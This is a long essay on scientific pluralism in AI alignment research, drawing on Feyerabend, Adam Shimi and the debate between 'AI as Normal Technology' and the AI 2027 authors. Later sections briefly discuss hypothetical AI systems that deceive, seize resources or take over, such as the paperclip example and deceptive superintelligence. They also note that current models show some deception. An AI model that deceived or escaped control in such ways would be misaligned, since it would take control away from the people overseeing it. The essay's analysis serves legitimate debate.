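In each of these cases, the argument protects a view because it could expose errors in the others. The kinetic theory deserved protection in 1890 because it could expose an error in thermodynamics, whether or not it was true. By the same reasoning, if agent foundations deserves protection because it might show what is wrong with testing and patching, then Narayanan and Kapoor's view deserves protection because it might show what is wrong with agent foundations. This is problem-level pluralism, and Feyerabend's argument gives no grounds for a narrower kind. By his standards, a theory that only offered another solution within the accepted framework would be the least valuable rival.

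Feyerabend's argument still applies once a field is established. If alignment researchers one day persuaded almost everybody, the principle they had relied on would protect whoever still disagreed. That makes it a better defense for a minority than "we are a young field", which stops applying as the field matures, and a more demanding one for a majority.

Relying on Feyerabend's case for many theories requires more than politeness toward opponents. An alignment researcher who cites Feyerabend but declines to look at the cases that favor Narayanan and Kapoor is doing what Feyerabend said cranks do, however good the researcher's theorems are. An AI ethicist who denounces agent foundations without having read any makes the same mistake as the 186 scientists who dismissed astrology as nonsense without having looked into it.

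## What defenders of speculative alignment research say about rival views

Feyerabend's argument does not justify welcoming rival solutions to a problem while excluding rival accounts of the problem itself. Some defenders of speculative alignment research have done this anyway, and Adam Shimi explained his reasons more fully than most. In 2022 he worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, where he searched the history of science for ways to speed up alignment research.

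### Productive mistakes

Shimi wrote that he wouldn't bet on any existing proposal for aligning AI, but that the field was still making progress. He saw no contradiction, because he thought research advances through "productive mistakes", ideas that are wrong or incomplete but contain part of the answer. He took the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who described his friend Yutaka Taniyama as having a gift for making mistakes in the right direction.

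He then went through his colleagues' projects, giving his doubts about each and his hopes for it. He worried that Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning did not address human values, which he considered the crucial part, and that its generality made it hard to share. He still wanted more people to work on it because it seemed promising for describing agents that reason about themselves.

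This is real pluralism, since he was asking for more of the work he disagreed with. But he also observed that these researchers all "get" the same basic ideas. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire power and resources. Another is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal.

"Get" in Shimi's standard could mean "understand" or "accept." Narayanan and Kapoor can understand instrumental convergence and still doubt that it describes the systems companies will build and deploy. They meet the standard if understanding is enough. If researchers must also accept the ideas, nobody who disputes the alignment field's diagnosis could meet it, however well informed.

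A commenter under the post proposed that, as an entry condition, an idea should at least have "a plausible story on reducing x-risk" (existential risk), since nobody should expect a marketing campaign for Oreos to solve alignment. This requires much less than proof, and agent foundations easily meets the condition. A claimed solution in a private vocabulary doesn't meet it until someone can follow the story. The condition concerns an idea's content, whereas Feyerabend's test for cranks concerns how people defend the idea. It isn't obviously biased against rivals, because Narayanan and Kapoor do have a story about how familiar safeguards prevent disasters. But somebody has to judge what is plausible, and alignment researchers would probably judge that story harshly.

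Another reply cast doubt on the historical argument. Many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but so did many ideas that really were worthless. Historians can also count an idea as a success if it turned out to be useful for anything, whereas alignment researchers need an idea that solves alignment. In one of Shimi's own examples, the debate over the foundations of mathematics helped create computer science, but that didn't help mathematicians who needed secure foundations.

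### Four levels

In a later post Shimi distinguished four levels at which researchers might want variety.

Individual pluralism means that one researcher, or one school, uses many methods. For example, in 2004 archaeologists at the Maya city of Tikal found the partly burned remains of two men who died in the fifth century. To reconstruct how they were sacrificed, researchers examined the bones, used isotopes to work out where the men came from, and compared the results with missionaries' reports, oral stories, buildings and pictures. Einstein, by contrast, did very well with a narrow set of methods.

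Approach pluralism means that several groups work on the same problem in different ways. Shimi's example comes from Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed an electric current through water and got hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other. If the current was breaking each water molecule in two, both gases should have appeared in the same place, but they appeared at separate wires, which could be inches apart.

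Some chemists thought the current carried one half of the molecule invisibly through the water. Theodor Grotthuss imagined a chain of molecules stretching between the wires. When the hydrogen at one end comes away, the oxygen it leaves behind takes the hydrogen from the next molecule, and so on down the line, until the last oxygen, left without hydrogen, comes out at the far end. Johann Ritter thought water was an element that did not break up but combined with positive electricity to make oxygen and with negative electricity to make hydrogen.

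Chang argues that chemists were wise not to settle on one school. Late in the nineteenth century, Svante Arrhenius needed ideas from three competing schools to explain how solutions conduct electricity. Jöns Jacob Berzelius had supplied the idea of charged particles, Rudolf Clausius had proposed that molecules come apart on their own, and Michael Faraday had weakened the influence of an older view of electrical attraction. If one school had driven out the others, Arrhenius could not have reached his theory by the same path.

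Operationalization pluralism concerns how researchers make a vague problem concrete, for instance by deciding what to measure. Nineteenth-century chemists knew that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the ratio is sixteen. So chemists needed the formula to find the atomic weights, and vice versa. They solved this problem because different groups made the idea of an atom concrete in different ways, by weight, by the volumes of gases, by which parts could replace each other in a compound, or by what an electric current could separate. By the 1860s they had combined several of these approaches and broadly agreed on the formulas we use now.

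Finally, problem pluralism means working on different problems, and Shimi thinks it is usually a mistake in alignment. He argues that researchers should spread out when the evidence is scattered and stay together when most of it is in one place. He thinks working on another problem is worthwhile if evidence about it also bears on the original one, but he doubts this will happen often. He had trouble finding a historical case where this kind of pluralism helped. He also worried that people would drift toward the easiest problems, which is harmless in ordinary science but dangerous when "we need to solve a specific problem or die".

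### When the question is wrong

Shimi's account of electrolysis contains something very close to the historical case he was looking for. Most of the competing theories tried to explain how the two halves of a broken water molecule get so far apart. Shimi himself remarks that this question was ill-posed, and chemists made progress by giving it up. They now explain the distance between the gases by two separate reactions, one at each wire, with charged particles carrying the current through the water between them, so no single molecule has to release its hydrogen at one wire and its oxygen at the other. Ritter had rejected the old question from the start. He was wrong about water, but Chang names the suppression of his view as the one major exception to the tolerance that otherwise served electrochemistry well.

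Shimi could reply that everyone was studying the same thing, current in water, so Ritter's theory was just another approach. That is fair, but then the level of a disagreement depends on how broadly someone states the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor are changing the subject if the problem is how to align a superintelligence, but if it is how to keep AI from causing a catastrophe, their reliance on familiar kinds of regulation is just another approach. The four levels help sort disagreements once people agree on how to state the problem, but they give no basis for choosing that statement.

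Shimi's test for problem pluralism also covers more research than he suggests. Evidence about how quickly hospitals and banks notice and withdraw faulty programs bears on whether people could correct a misaligned AI after releasing it. Someone who collects that evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons also helps alignment researchers, even without intending to.

Shimi has another defense, because he doesn't think any rule of method holds in every science. He criticizes Karl Popper, Kuhn and even Feyerabend for looking for such rules. He says physicists can often guess correctly that a simple mathematical function lies behind their data, while people who study social processes can't count on this. On this view, different fields may deserve different treatment. That is compatible with symmetry as long as whoever treats them differently can name the relevant difference, and Shimi names one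 when he says that alignment is a problem people have to solve.

### Solve it or die

In the early 1880s beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart, was killing many Japanese sailors. Many doctors assumed a germ was responsible and set out to find it. Takaki Kanehiro, a navy doctor, suspected the sailors' diet, which was mostly white rice. On one long training voyage, 169 of 376 men had fallen ill and 25 had died. In 1884 Takaki had another ship follow much the same route with more meat, milk and bread on board, and nobody died of the disease. He mistakenly credited the protein, when the men had actually lacked vitamin B1. The leading army doctors continued to believe the germ theory and serve white rice, and about 27,000 soldiers died of beriberi during the war with Russia in 1904 and 1905.

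Takaki's theory was a productive mistake about what kind of problem beriberi was. The army urgently needed to stop the disease, but that need gave its doctors no reason to keep assuming that a germ caused it.

The best reply on Shimi's behalf appeals to the division of labor. A team that reopens its basic premises every week won't finish anything, and people working on alignment can reasonably leave it to others to ask whether alignment is the right problem. This justifies a focused team or a funder with a narrow mission. A cancer charity, for example, doesn't have to fund people who think cancer research is overrated. But the argument works only if others do ask that question and alignment researchers sometimes read their work. Governments can't use it, because they are responsible for whichever problem turns out to be real.

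A stronger argument is that extinction would be so much worse than any other outcome that even a modest chance of it should come first. Suppose a funder with $100 million is 80 percent sure that alignment researchers have described the danger correctly, and 20 percent sure that an equally terrible danger lies somewhere else. Suppose also that each dollar does the same amount of good if it goes to the real danger and none otherwise. If the funder spends everything on alignment, the expected amount going to the real danger is $80 million. A perfect $1 million study of which description is correct would raise that to $99 million. Even a $1 million study that caught the mistake only one time in twenty, and never raised a false alarm, would raise it to slightly over $80 million. So when both dangers are equally bad, high stakes are a reason to pay people to challenge the description of the problem.

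The result changes if the danger from misaligned AI is a hundred times worse than the alternative. Taking $1 million away from alignment then does more expected harm than even the perfect study could prevent. So the argument from stakes can justify ignoring rival accounts of the problem only for someone who already believes that the rivals' problems are far smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe that, and neither does an AI ethicist who fears that automation will permanently concentrate power.

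Without some limit on how small a probability can count, the argument would also protect a stranger who announces that a certain sequence of words will destroy the universe, since the stranger is describing higher stakes than any alignment researcher. Alignment researchers have much better arguments than the stranger, and a defense of their research has to rest on those arguments, not on the stakes alone.

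Shimi's remaining worry, that easier problems draw people away, is partly right, because researchers like to publish and tractable problems make that easier. But easier approaches to a problem also draw people away from harder ones. An experiment on a current chatbot can take weeks and produce a paper, while a theory of agency can take years and produce nothing. Shimi does not conclude from this that the field should do without the experiments. He could answer that an easy approach at least aims at the right problem, but then he would be objecting to the other problems because they are the wrong ones, not because they are easy.

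Critics make the same complaint about speculative alignment research, that it diverts attention from the real problem. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI) "as the sole focus". It objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable existing models urgently need governing. Researchers could measure how much attention moves from one subject to the other, but showing that the shift is bad requires a judgment about which problem matters more.

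### Refine and other calls for variety

Shimi tried to put his pluralism into practice with Refine, a three-month paid fellowship for people who wanted to start new lines of conceptual alignment research. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he told newcomers that they didn't need to master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning. He added that without feedback it is hard to keep one's work relevant to "the core problem". On paper, Refine was open to different people and methods but not to different views of the problem, though it may have been more open in practice. LessWrong's *Refine* index includes an August 2022 post about what would happen if people approached AI safety as a technical engineering safety problem, which is not so far from treating AI as a normal technology.

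In November 2022, Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that he did not plan to run more groups. He said that fully aiming at the original target would have taken more effort, and that another training program was already doing a great job of bringing in conceptual researchers. A single group of fellows is too little evidence to show whether his kind of pluralism works.

The software company AE Studio made a similar appeal in late 2023. It argued that the popular research agendas might be stuck at local maxima, meaning they were better than similar approaches but worse than some very different one that nobody had looked at. It offered prizes for neglected ideas and listed ten of its own, such as copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy or using brain implants to make human researchers smarter. These ideas are adventurous, but all ten serve the goal of getting through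 the arrival of superintelligent AI. Alignment experts were to review the entries, so a proposal arguing that superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about would have gone to reviewers whose views it contradicted.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, went further, complaining that people in AI safety treated outsiders as not worth talking to until they had absorbed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some essays by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. If everyone has to accept the same reading before being heard, they are likely to make the same mistakes. The writer gave an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who found that classic arguments for a sudden leap to superintelligence did not distinguish a leap to human-level AI from a leap beyond it.

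The writer anticipated the objection that nobody would take seriously a biologist who started again from Lamarck, and answered that biologists can test their theories while AI safety researchers mostly can't yet. This argument uses the pluralist defense against the people who usually benefit from it. Commenters replied that the field was less uniform than the writer thought. One had started working on safety before reading *Superintelligence* and had disliked MIRI's approach.

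Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a philosophical version of the case in a 2020 talk. Tan thought alignment researchers relied on a narrow set of ideas, among them that rationality means maximizing expected value and that people are driven by something like reward. On one reading of Confucian ethics, norms of courtesy have value in themselves, and people learn what to value by taking part in them. If so, an AI that learns each person's preferences and then adds them up starts in the wrong place, because people form those preferences through shared norms.

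Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarizing alignment research, replied that Tan had a different problem in mind. Shah agreed that the field is parochial and needs many philosophies if alignment means working out what is good and having a machine pursue it. But he thought alignment meant getting a machine to do a particular task in the way its user intended, which requires much less philosophy. He said markets, governments and public pressure would decide which tasks machines do. He thought his view might well be less common among alignment researchers.

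Alignment researchers were therefore already working with rival accounts of the problem, and the field still functioned. Shah also argued that alignment was too small to diversify in 2020. He said that a field with a million researchers should certainly diversify and a field with five almost certainly shouldn't. This is a good reason for a difference in treatment, because it applies to small fields whatever their researchers believe. But the argument weakens as a field grows, and alignment now has far more people and money than it did in 2020, so anyone who accepted it then should be more willing to diversify now.

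### A statement without a boundary

The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), the most ambitious pluralist document of these years, covers existential risk in general. It came out of a four-day workshop that research centers at Oxford and Cambridge held that year. Gideon Futerman coordinated the statement and was its principal author, and 17 others signed it, including Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Paul Edwards of Stanford, the modeler Erica Thompson, and David Thorstad, a philosopher known for criticizing common arguments about existential risk.

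The signatories disagree about what existential risk is. For some it means extinction or the collapse of society, for others the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and some don't separate it from threats to particular communities and ways of life. They write that they are still uncertain which questions to ask. Their pluralism about the problem itself goes well beyond Shimi's.

The signatories give four reasons for pluralism. First, evidence is so sparse that no single approach has a decisive case, so researchers should hedge their bets. Second, people who disagree may discover things that none of them would have found alone. Third, reducing risk takes political support, and a varied community can build broader coalitions. Fourth, nobody knows which ethical theory is correct. The first reason is the usual pluralist defense, but the signatories draw the conclusion that most of its users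 avoid. The third is a different kind of reason, since a view can be politically useful even if it is unlikely to be true.

The signatories also want more people to share the power to hand out support, which a few funders now hold. They cite *Democratising Risk*, a critical 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Unusually for a manifesto, they admit that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict, require powerful people to give up some influence, and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

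When Futerman posted the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Quinn downvoted it as "applause-lighting pluralism". An applause light is a phrase that invites approval without committing anyone to anything. Quinn wanted lists of which neglected views deserved another look and which did not. John Halstead, a researcher who had written about climate risk, wrote that if differences are a strength, the field should recruit homophobes, Trump supporters and people who want China to invade Taiwan. Since the signatories presumably didn't want that, he argued, they should give criteria for how much diversity was enough.

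Futerman conceded that "ultimately the tent has to stop somewhere", and he did not want racists or homophobes inside it. He also raised a harder case, asking why the field should exclude people who think God will bring about the apocalypse. But he thought Halstead was wrong to reject pluralism over this difficulty, because a principle can be good even if its boundary is hard to draw. He expected a more pluralistic community to work out its own limits over time, better than the signatories could in advance. Asked for specifics, he named several neglected methods, such as studying what makes societies vulnerable instead of what might strike them, and a conservative philosophy of risk inspired by Edmund Burke.

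Both have a point. Halstead is right that a call for diversity with no entry condition leaves all the difficult decisions to whoever applies it, and his suspicion that they would apply it to suit their own politics was reasonable. But his examples mix the question of what conduct to exclude, such as abusing colleagues, with the question of which views deserve a hearing, such as those of a polite racist or a believer in divine apocalypse. Futerman answered the second question mainly by trusting the community to answer it later, and it is hard to ask for that trust from people who expect to be excluded.

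Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) notes that developers who build values into AI have to choose which values to include and how to measure them. Someone also has to settle who may make those choices and by what process. The signatories said a fair amount about who should have power over support, but very little about the process those people should use to decide.

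A commenter familiar with the Cambridge center warned that opening a field to many views doesn't give them equal room. Some of the unorthodox groups there, the commenter said, were far more activist than others and crowded out the quieter ones. Futerman agreed that this would be difficult. He also told another reader that he wasn't sure technical alignment research, when separated from strategy, gained much from being fully inside the new field, though he added that many signatories would probably disagree.

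### Isolated demands for rigor

Many people in the alignment community read the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose Slate Star Codex post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) gave them a name for applying a standard only where it suits. Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus explains that nothing stays the same, so the cow he took is not the cow the rancher owned. Yet when he puts the proceeds in the bank, he expects to get them back. Heraclitus could consistently give up property altogether, or keep his theory and still respect other people's cows, but he can't consistently apply the theory only to the ranchers.

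Alexander's scientific example is a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps, he asks for a stricter test of statistical significance. They provide one, and he asks for a randomized trial. They persuade the governments of the world to run one, and he worries about unpublished studies. Then someone reports a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction at six restaurants in Ohio, and he declares the question closed. Each of his requests is sensible on its own, so the unfairness shows only when someone compares them with what he accepts from the other side.

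On Slate Star Codex, Alexander gave the community its own rule of symmetry. The test is whether a person would apply the same argument equally to everything else. Alexander does not object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubting the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as strict about everything else.

Community members use the rule against isolated demands, sometimes to defend their own side. In 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained about a critic who had objected when Yudkowsky claimed a good "track record" for informal predictions. The critic had argued that the term should be reserved for formal forecasts but, according to Bensinger, then welcomed an argument that Yudkowsky's informal predictions gave him a bad track record. If Bensinger described this correctly, the critic clearly broke the rule. People also apply the rule to themselves. Another commenter asked for a more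 formal review of a long report, but admitted in the same comment that this was an isolated demand, since few similar organizations had such a process.

An early commenter on Slate Star Codex's essay about isolated demands for rigor applied its rule to Yudkowsky, saying that he held everything to scientific standards except his favorite interpretation of quantum mechanics. Others replied that Yudkowsky applied a different standard, Bayesian probability, to everything, including quantum mechanics. To show that someone is making an isolated demand, a critic first has to know which general rule the person follows, and people can often describe their rule in a way that makes them look consistent.

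It can also be legitimate to hold some claims to a stricter standard than others. Alexander notes that when twenty studies find that a supplement doesn't cure cancer and one finds that it does, a reader should doubt the one. The claim has more evidence against it, so it needs more evidence in its favor. In the dispute over AI, however, each side thinks the other is making the unusual claim. Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden takeover needs special proof because technology has spread slowly for centuries. Alignment researchers think the optimists need special proof, since it would be strange if people stayed in control of something much cleverer than they are. The rule against isolated demands for rigor is useful for catching someone who keeps changing standards, but it doesn't settle where the burden of proof lies when both sides apply their standards consistently.

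### Statements from 2025 and 2026

A handful of essays can't show what several hundred alignment researchers think. Shimi, Tan and Futerman cared enough about pluralism to write about it at length, so they are probably friendlier to rivals than their colleagues are. Since Shimi, one of the field's most enthusiastic pluralists, hesitates over rival accounts of the problem, colleagues who have never written about pluralism may well hesitate more, though only a survey could confirm this.

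More recent statements by defenders, such as Altair's in 2025 and Resolution's in 2026, also take the alignment problem as given. Their rivals start from their own premises too. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, advertises analysis of AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". It is fine for a newsletter to have a thesis, but that means this one is not a neutral forum either.

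In January 2026 a Finnish writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked alignment advocates to meet a standard of proof much like the one the pluralist defense is meant to resist. The post, *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, criticized *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress toward superintelligence told partly as a story, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writer argued that stories are not evidence, because somebody can always tell another story with a different ending. The writer also argued that predictive models experts haven't widely accepted deserve strong skepticism, since a modeler can adjust the assumptions to get the desired answer, and that existential risk from AI is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

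After a critical reply, the writer agreed that the published objections to *AI 2027* did not amount to an academic consensus either, and explained that academics had hardly discussed the forecast. This adequately defends the objections. Pointing out an arithmetical mistake in a model doesn't require a consensus, and someone who calls for drastic action needs more evidence than someone who points out a gap. But the writer had also argued that AI risk is neither important, neglected nor tractable, and had read one of the book's parables as comparing building godlike AI to making gold from lead, which the writer considered equally impossible. Those are predictions about the future of a technology, and no academic consensus supports them. If the writer applied the consensus standard evenly, they would have to hold these predictions as tentatively as the forecasts in *AI 2027*.

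The writer was more even-handed about what to do. Finland keeps stockpiles and plans for crises that nobody can foresee, and the writer thought it reasonable to include hypothetical AI threats in such general preparation, because it costs little and helps in many emergencies. Someone who opposes taking drastic measures on thin evidence is not necessarily making an isolated demand for rigor, provided they would also oppose equally drastic measures to speed AI up.

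Researchers who study AI's present harms might supply a standard for everyone in the field. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers usually equate rigor with applying mathematical and statistical methods correctly, and that this narrow idea has contributed to overblown claims about what AI systems can do. The paper argues that researchers should also define their concepts clearly, report their work properly, and draw only the conclusions their evidence supports.

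Agent foundations would do well on clear concepts, which are most of what it produces, and less well on showing that its conclusions apply to real machines. A study of biased hiring software might have excellent data but a vague idea of fairness. Olteanu and colleagues also ask what background knowledge led researchers to choose their topic, and how their community's norms and beliefs influenced the work. To answer, Shimi would have to explain why he takes the alignment problem as given, and an AI ethicist would have to explain why present harms should come first.

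## The dispute with the view of AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. The forecast *AI 2027* had come out about two weeks earlier, and readers soon treated the two as opposite poles of the debate. The two groups behind them have argued since then in essays, recorded debates and a joint statement. Both make predictions about the future, and each thinks the other is speculating. Their exchange is therefore a good test of whether people judge a rival's speculation by the standard they want for their own.

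### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think a better AI model changes little by itself. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products (innovation). People and firms decide to use the products (adoption), and use spreads through society (diffusion), which may mean reorganizing firms and changing laws. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so they think even a sudden jump in what models can do would take decades to transform the economy.

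The main precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. For almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, dynamos had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained much more once they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which required new ways to organize, hire and train workers.

"AI as Normal Technology" also describes a program that the hospital software company Epic sold to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. Mistakes like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly.

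The same way of thinking leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a different safety strategy. If AI gains power as it becomes more capable, people could lose control of it. Alignment researchers doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep it from gaining power, using audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutoffs. They don't expect alignment to stop misuse, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

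### A risk that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but further research could tell. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, so the uncertainty came from the astronomers' lack of knowledge, and more measurements removed it. By contrast, when an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, most of the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet, and further observation is unlikely to resolve it.

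Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment resembles the asteroid because the case for it rests on assumptions that may be false. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. They answer that nobody would give such power to a system that hadn't proved itself on smaller jobs. If a robot stole paperclips from a store because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off. They accept that leading models already show some deception, but consider this an engineering problem that developers can work on.

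The asteroid YR4 is a good precedent for alignment research. Although the risk might have been zero, astronomers kept observing the asteroid until they knew. If misalignment is speculative in the same sense, somebody should find out whether the assumptions behind it are true, and much speculative alignment research tries to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor have little reason to object, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself.

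But astronomers had seven years, and they knew that more measurements would settle the question before 2032. An alignment researcher worries that decisive evidence of a deceptive superintelligence would come too late for anyone to act on it.

### Money for research, no compromise on restrictions

Many people in AI safety multiply the probability of a catastrophe by how bad it would be, and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this for AI because nobody has a sound basis for the probability. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck, but there is no such record or exact model for AI catastrophe. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

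"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that compromise on restrictive policy won't work. Limiting who can obtain powerful AI, which the paper calls nonproliferation, might help contain a superintelligence, but it would give a few companies even more control over the market. Releasing models openly would spread that control but might let a superintelligence loose. The paper favors resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage from whatever goes wrong. Most of the measures it recommends, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in any future. Some, such as promoting open models, would help only if AI is a normal technology, and the paper recommends pursuing these too, cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

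A legal review on Jotwell interprets "AI as Normal Technology" as saying that new AI safety laws would be premature. That overstates the paper's position, since it supports some laws now, including transparency requirements. But the review does identify an imbalance. The paper argues that governments should avoid restrictions that reasonable people can reject, and alignment researchers could make the same objection to open release, which exposes everyone to a danger that many never agreed to bear.

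Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is healthy in research funding. They complain that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more funding for questions that matter on their view, such as how criminals actually use AI. They can consistently seek support for their own research while opposing their rivals' influence over restrictive laws, because a funder can divide a budget between two views, while a government has to either require a license for powerful models or not.

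"AI as Normal Technology" also asks readers to treat its argument leniently. It describes itself as stating a worldview instead of defending a proposition, declines to answer objections one by one, and calls itself an initial articulation that later work will develop. Feyerabend asked for the same leniency toward young theories. The essay also shares the pluralist's diagnosis of AI research, saying that the field has a history of herding around popular ideas and sidelined neural networks for decades.

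In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took up Narayanan and Kapoor's question of whether AI is normal. According to their sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he accepted their account of the labor market but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary restrictions. They replied that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that hasn't occurred, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They don't rule out such restrictions, and they consider American export controls on chips a modest example. They also object on practical grounds that nonproliferation gains very little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

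### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One of the writers was Scott Alexander, who had warned against isolated demands for rigor a decade earlier. The reply rejects six claims that it attributes to the essay: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has firm speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that governments can set speculative risks aside, and that they needn't prepare for distant ones.

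On diffusion, the AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis program, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Doctors hardly matter to the *AI 2027* scenario anyway, because it depends on AI companies, governments and armies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is awkward for their case. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research immediately, without waiting for anyone to redesign a factory. This is a serious problem for an argument from the history of electricity, because dynamos couldn't help design their successors as AI models might.

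The AI Futures Project calls the category of speculative risk both incoherent and dangerous. Nuclear war was supposed to be a non-speculative risk, but forecasters disagree about its probability too. On the prediction site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Someone who knew the whole future would put both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0 or 100 percent. Unknown facts could also be decisive in both cases, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AIs will behave like agents.

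This shows that we estimate the two risks in much the same way, but it doesn't entirely remove the distinction between them. Nuclear weapons exist, and we know how a nuclear war could begin. Nobody has shown that an AI could take over the world, and it may be impossible. The AI Futures Project agrees that the AI case is harder but calls this a difference of degree.

The AI Futures Project draws its point about danger from the start of the Covid pandemic. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described one camp that extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a global disaster, and another that distrusted the extrapolation and expected the world to go on much as usual, as it usually does. The AI Futures Project thinks people in the second camp treated their uncertainty as a reason to act as if they were safe. It acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's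 comet in 1910, and asks only that people act on their best judgment when they can't be certain. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much to spend, and Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend preparation.

The most damaging objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard inconsistently. They take very seriously the possibility that AI will erode social trust, but nobody has an exact model of how AI affects social trust or is sure that the effect will be bad. If missing models and disputed assumptions disqualify a risk from guiding policy, they should disqualify this one too. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that earlier technologies have eroded social trust, while no machine takeover has ever happened. But this reply assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies, which their opponents deny, so Narayanan and Kapoor do seem to demand more of their rivals' speculation than of their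 own.

The AI Futures Project is less convincing about money. It denies that safety research neglects the concerns of the normal-technology view, on the grounds that papers at major AI conferences on topics like bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also estimates that Microsoft alone has over 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness, while all companies together have roughly 125 working on alignment. These numbers are fair evidence against the claim that alignment dominates AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for things like studies of how attackers use AI, and there may be very few of those among the papers on fairness.

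### A breakthrough that should not count

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because his reply "mostly talks past us". He had asked why evolution on the African savanna should have produced the best possible forecasters, but they had never said it did, since they think human ability comes from tools and training. He had also centered the dispute on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They had barely mentioned it because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie mostly outside AI systems, where better design can't remove them.

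They are right about the savanna. But critics who reject a worldview often misdescribe it, and if that always excused its authors from replying, only people who already agreed with it could criticize it. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by debating their opponents in person, which by Feyerabend's standard is the opposite of what a crank does. They say they had done so eight to ten times in the previous year.

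The *Guide* also discusses GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model disappointed many people, and some of them became more sympathetic to the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they had misunderstood the view, which predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. A disappointing model is therefore no evidence for it. They added that a breakthrough tomorrow "shouldn't cause you to be more skeptical" either.

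Altair makes a very similar argument about agent foundations. Altair considers experiments on current models irrelevant because the theory isn't about them, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider announcements of new models irrelevant because their theory is about what happens afterward. There is nothing wrong with either argument in itself, since a theory doesn't have to account for things outside its subject. It also speaks well of Narayanan and Kapoor that they turned away evidence that seemed to help them. But their view is easier to test, because anyone can check its predictions about adoption in the coming years, while the relevance of agent foundations theorems to real machines may stay uncertain for much longer.

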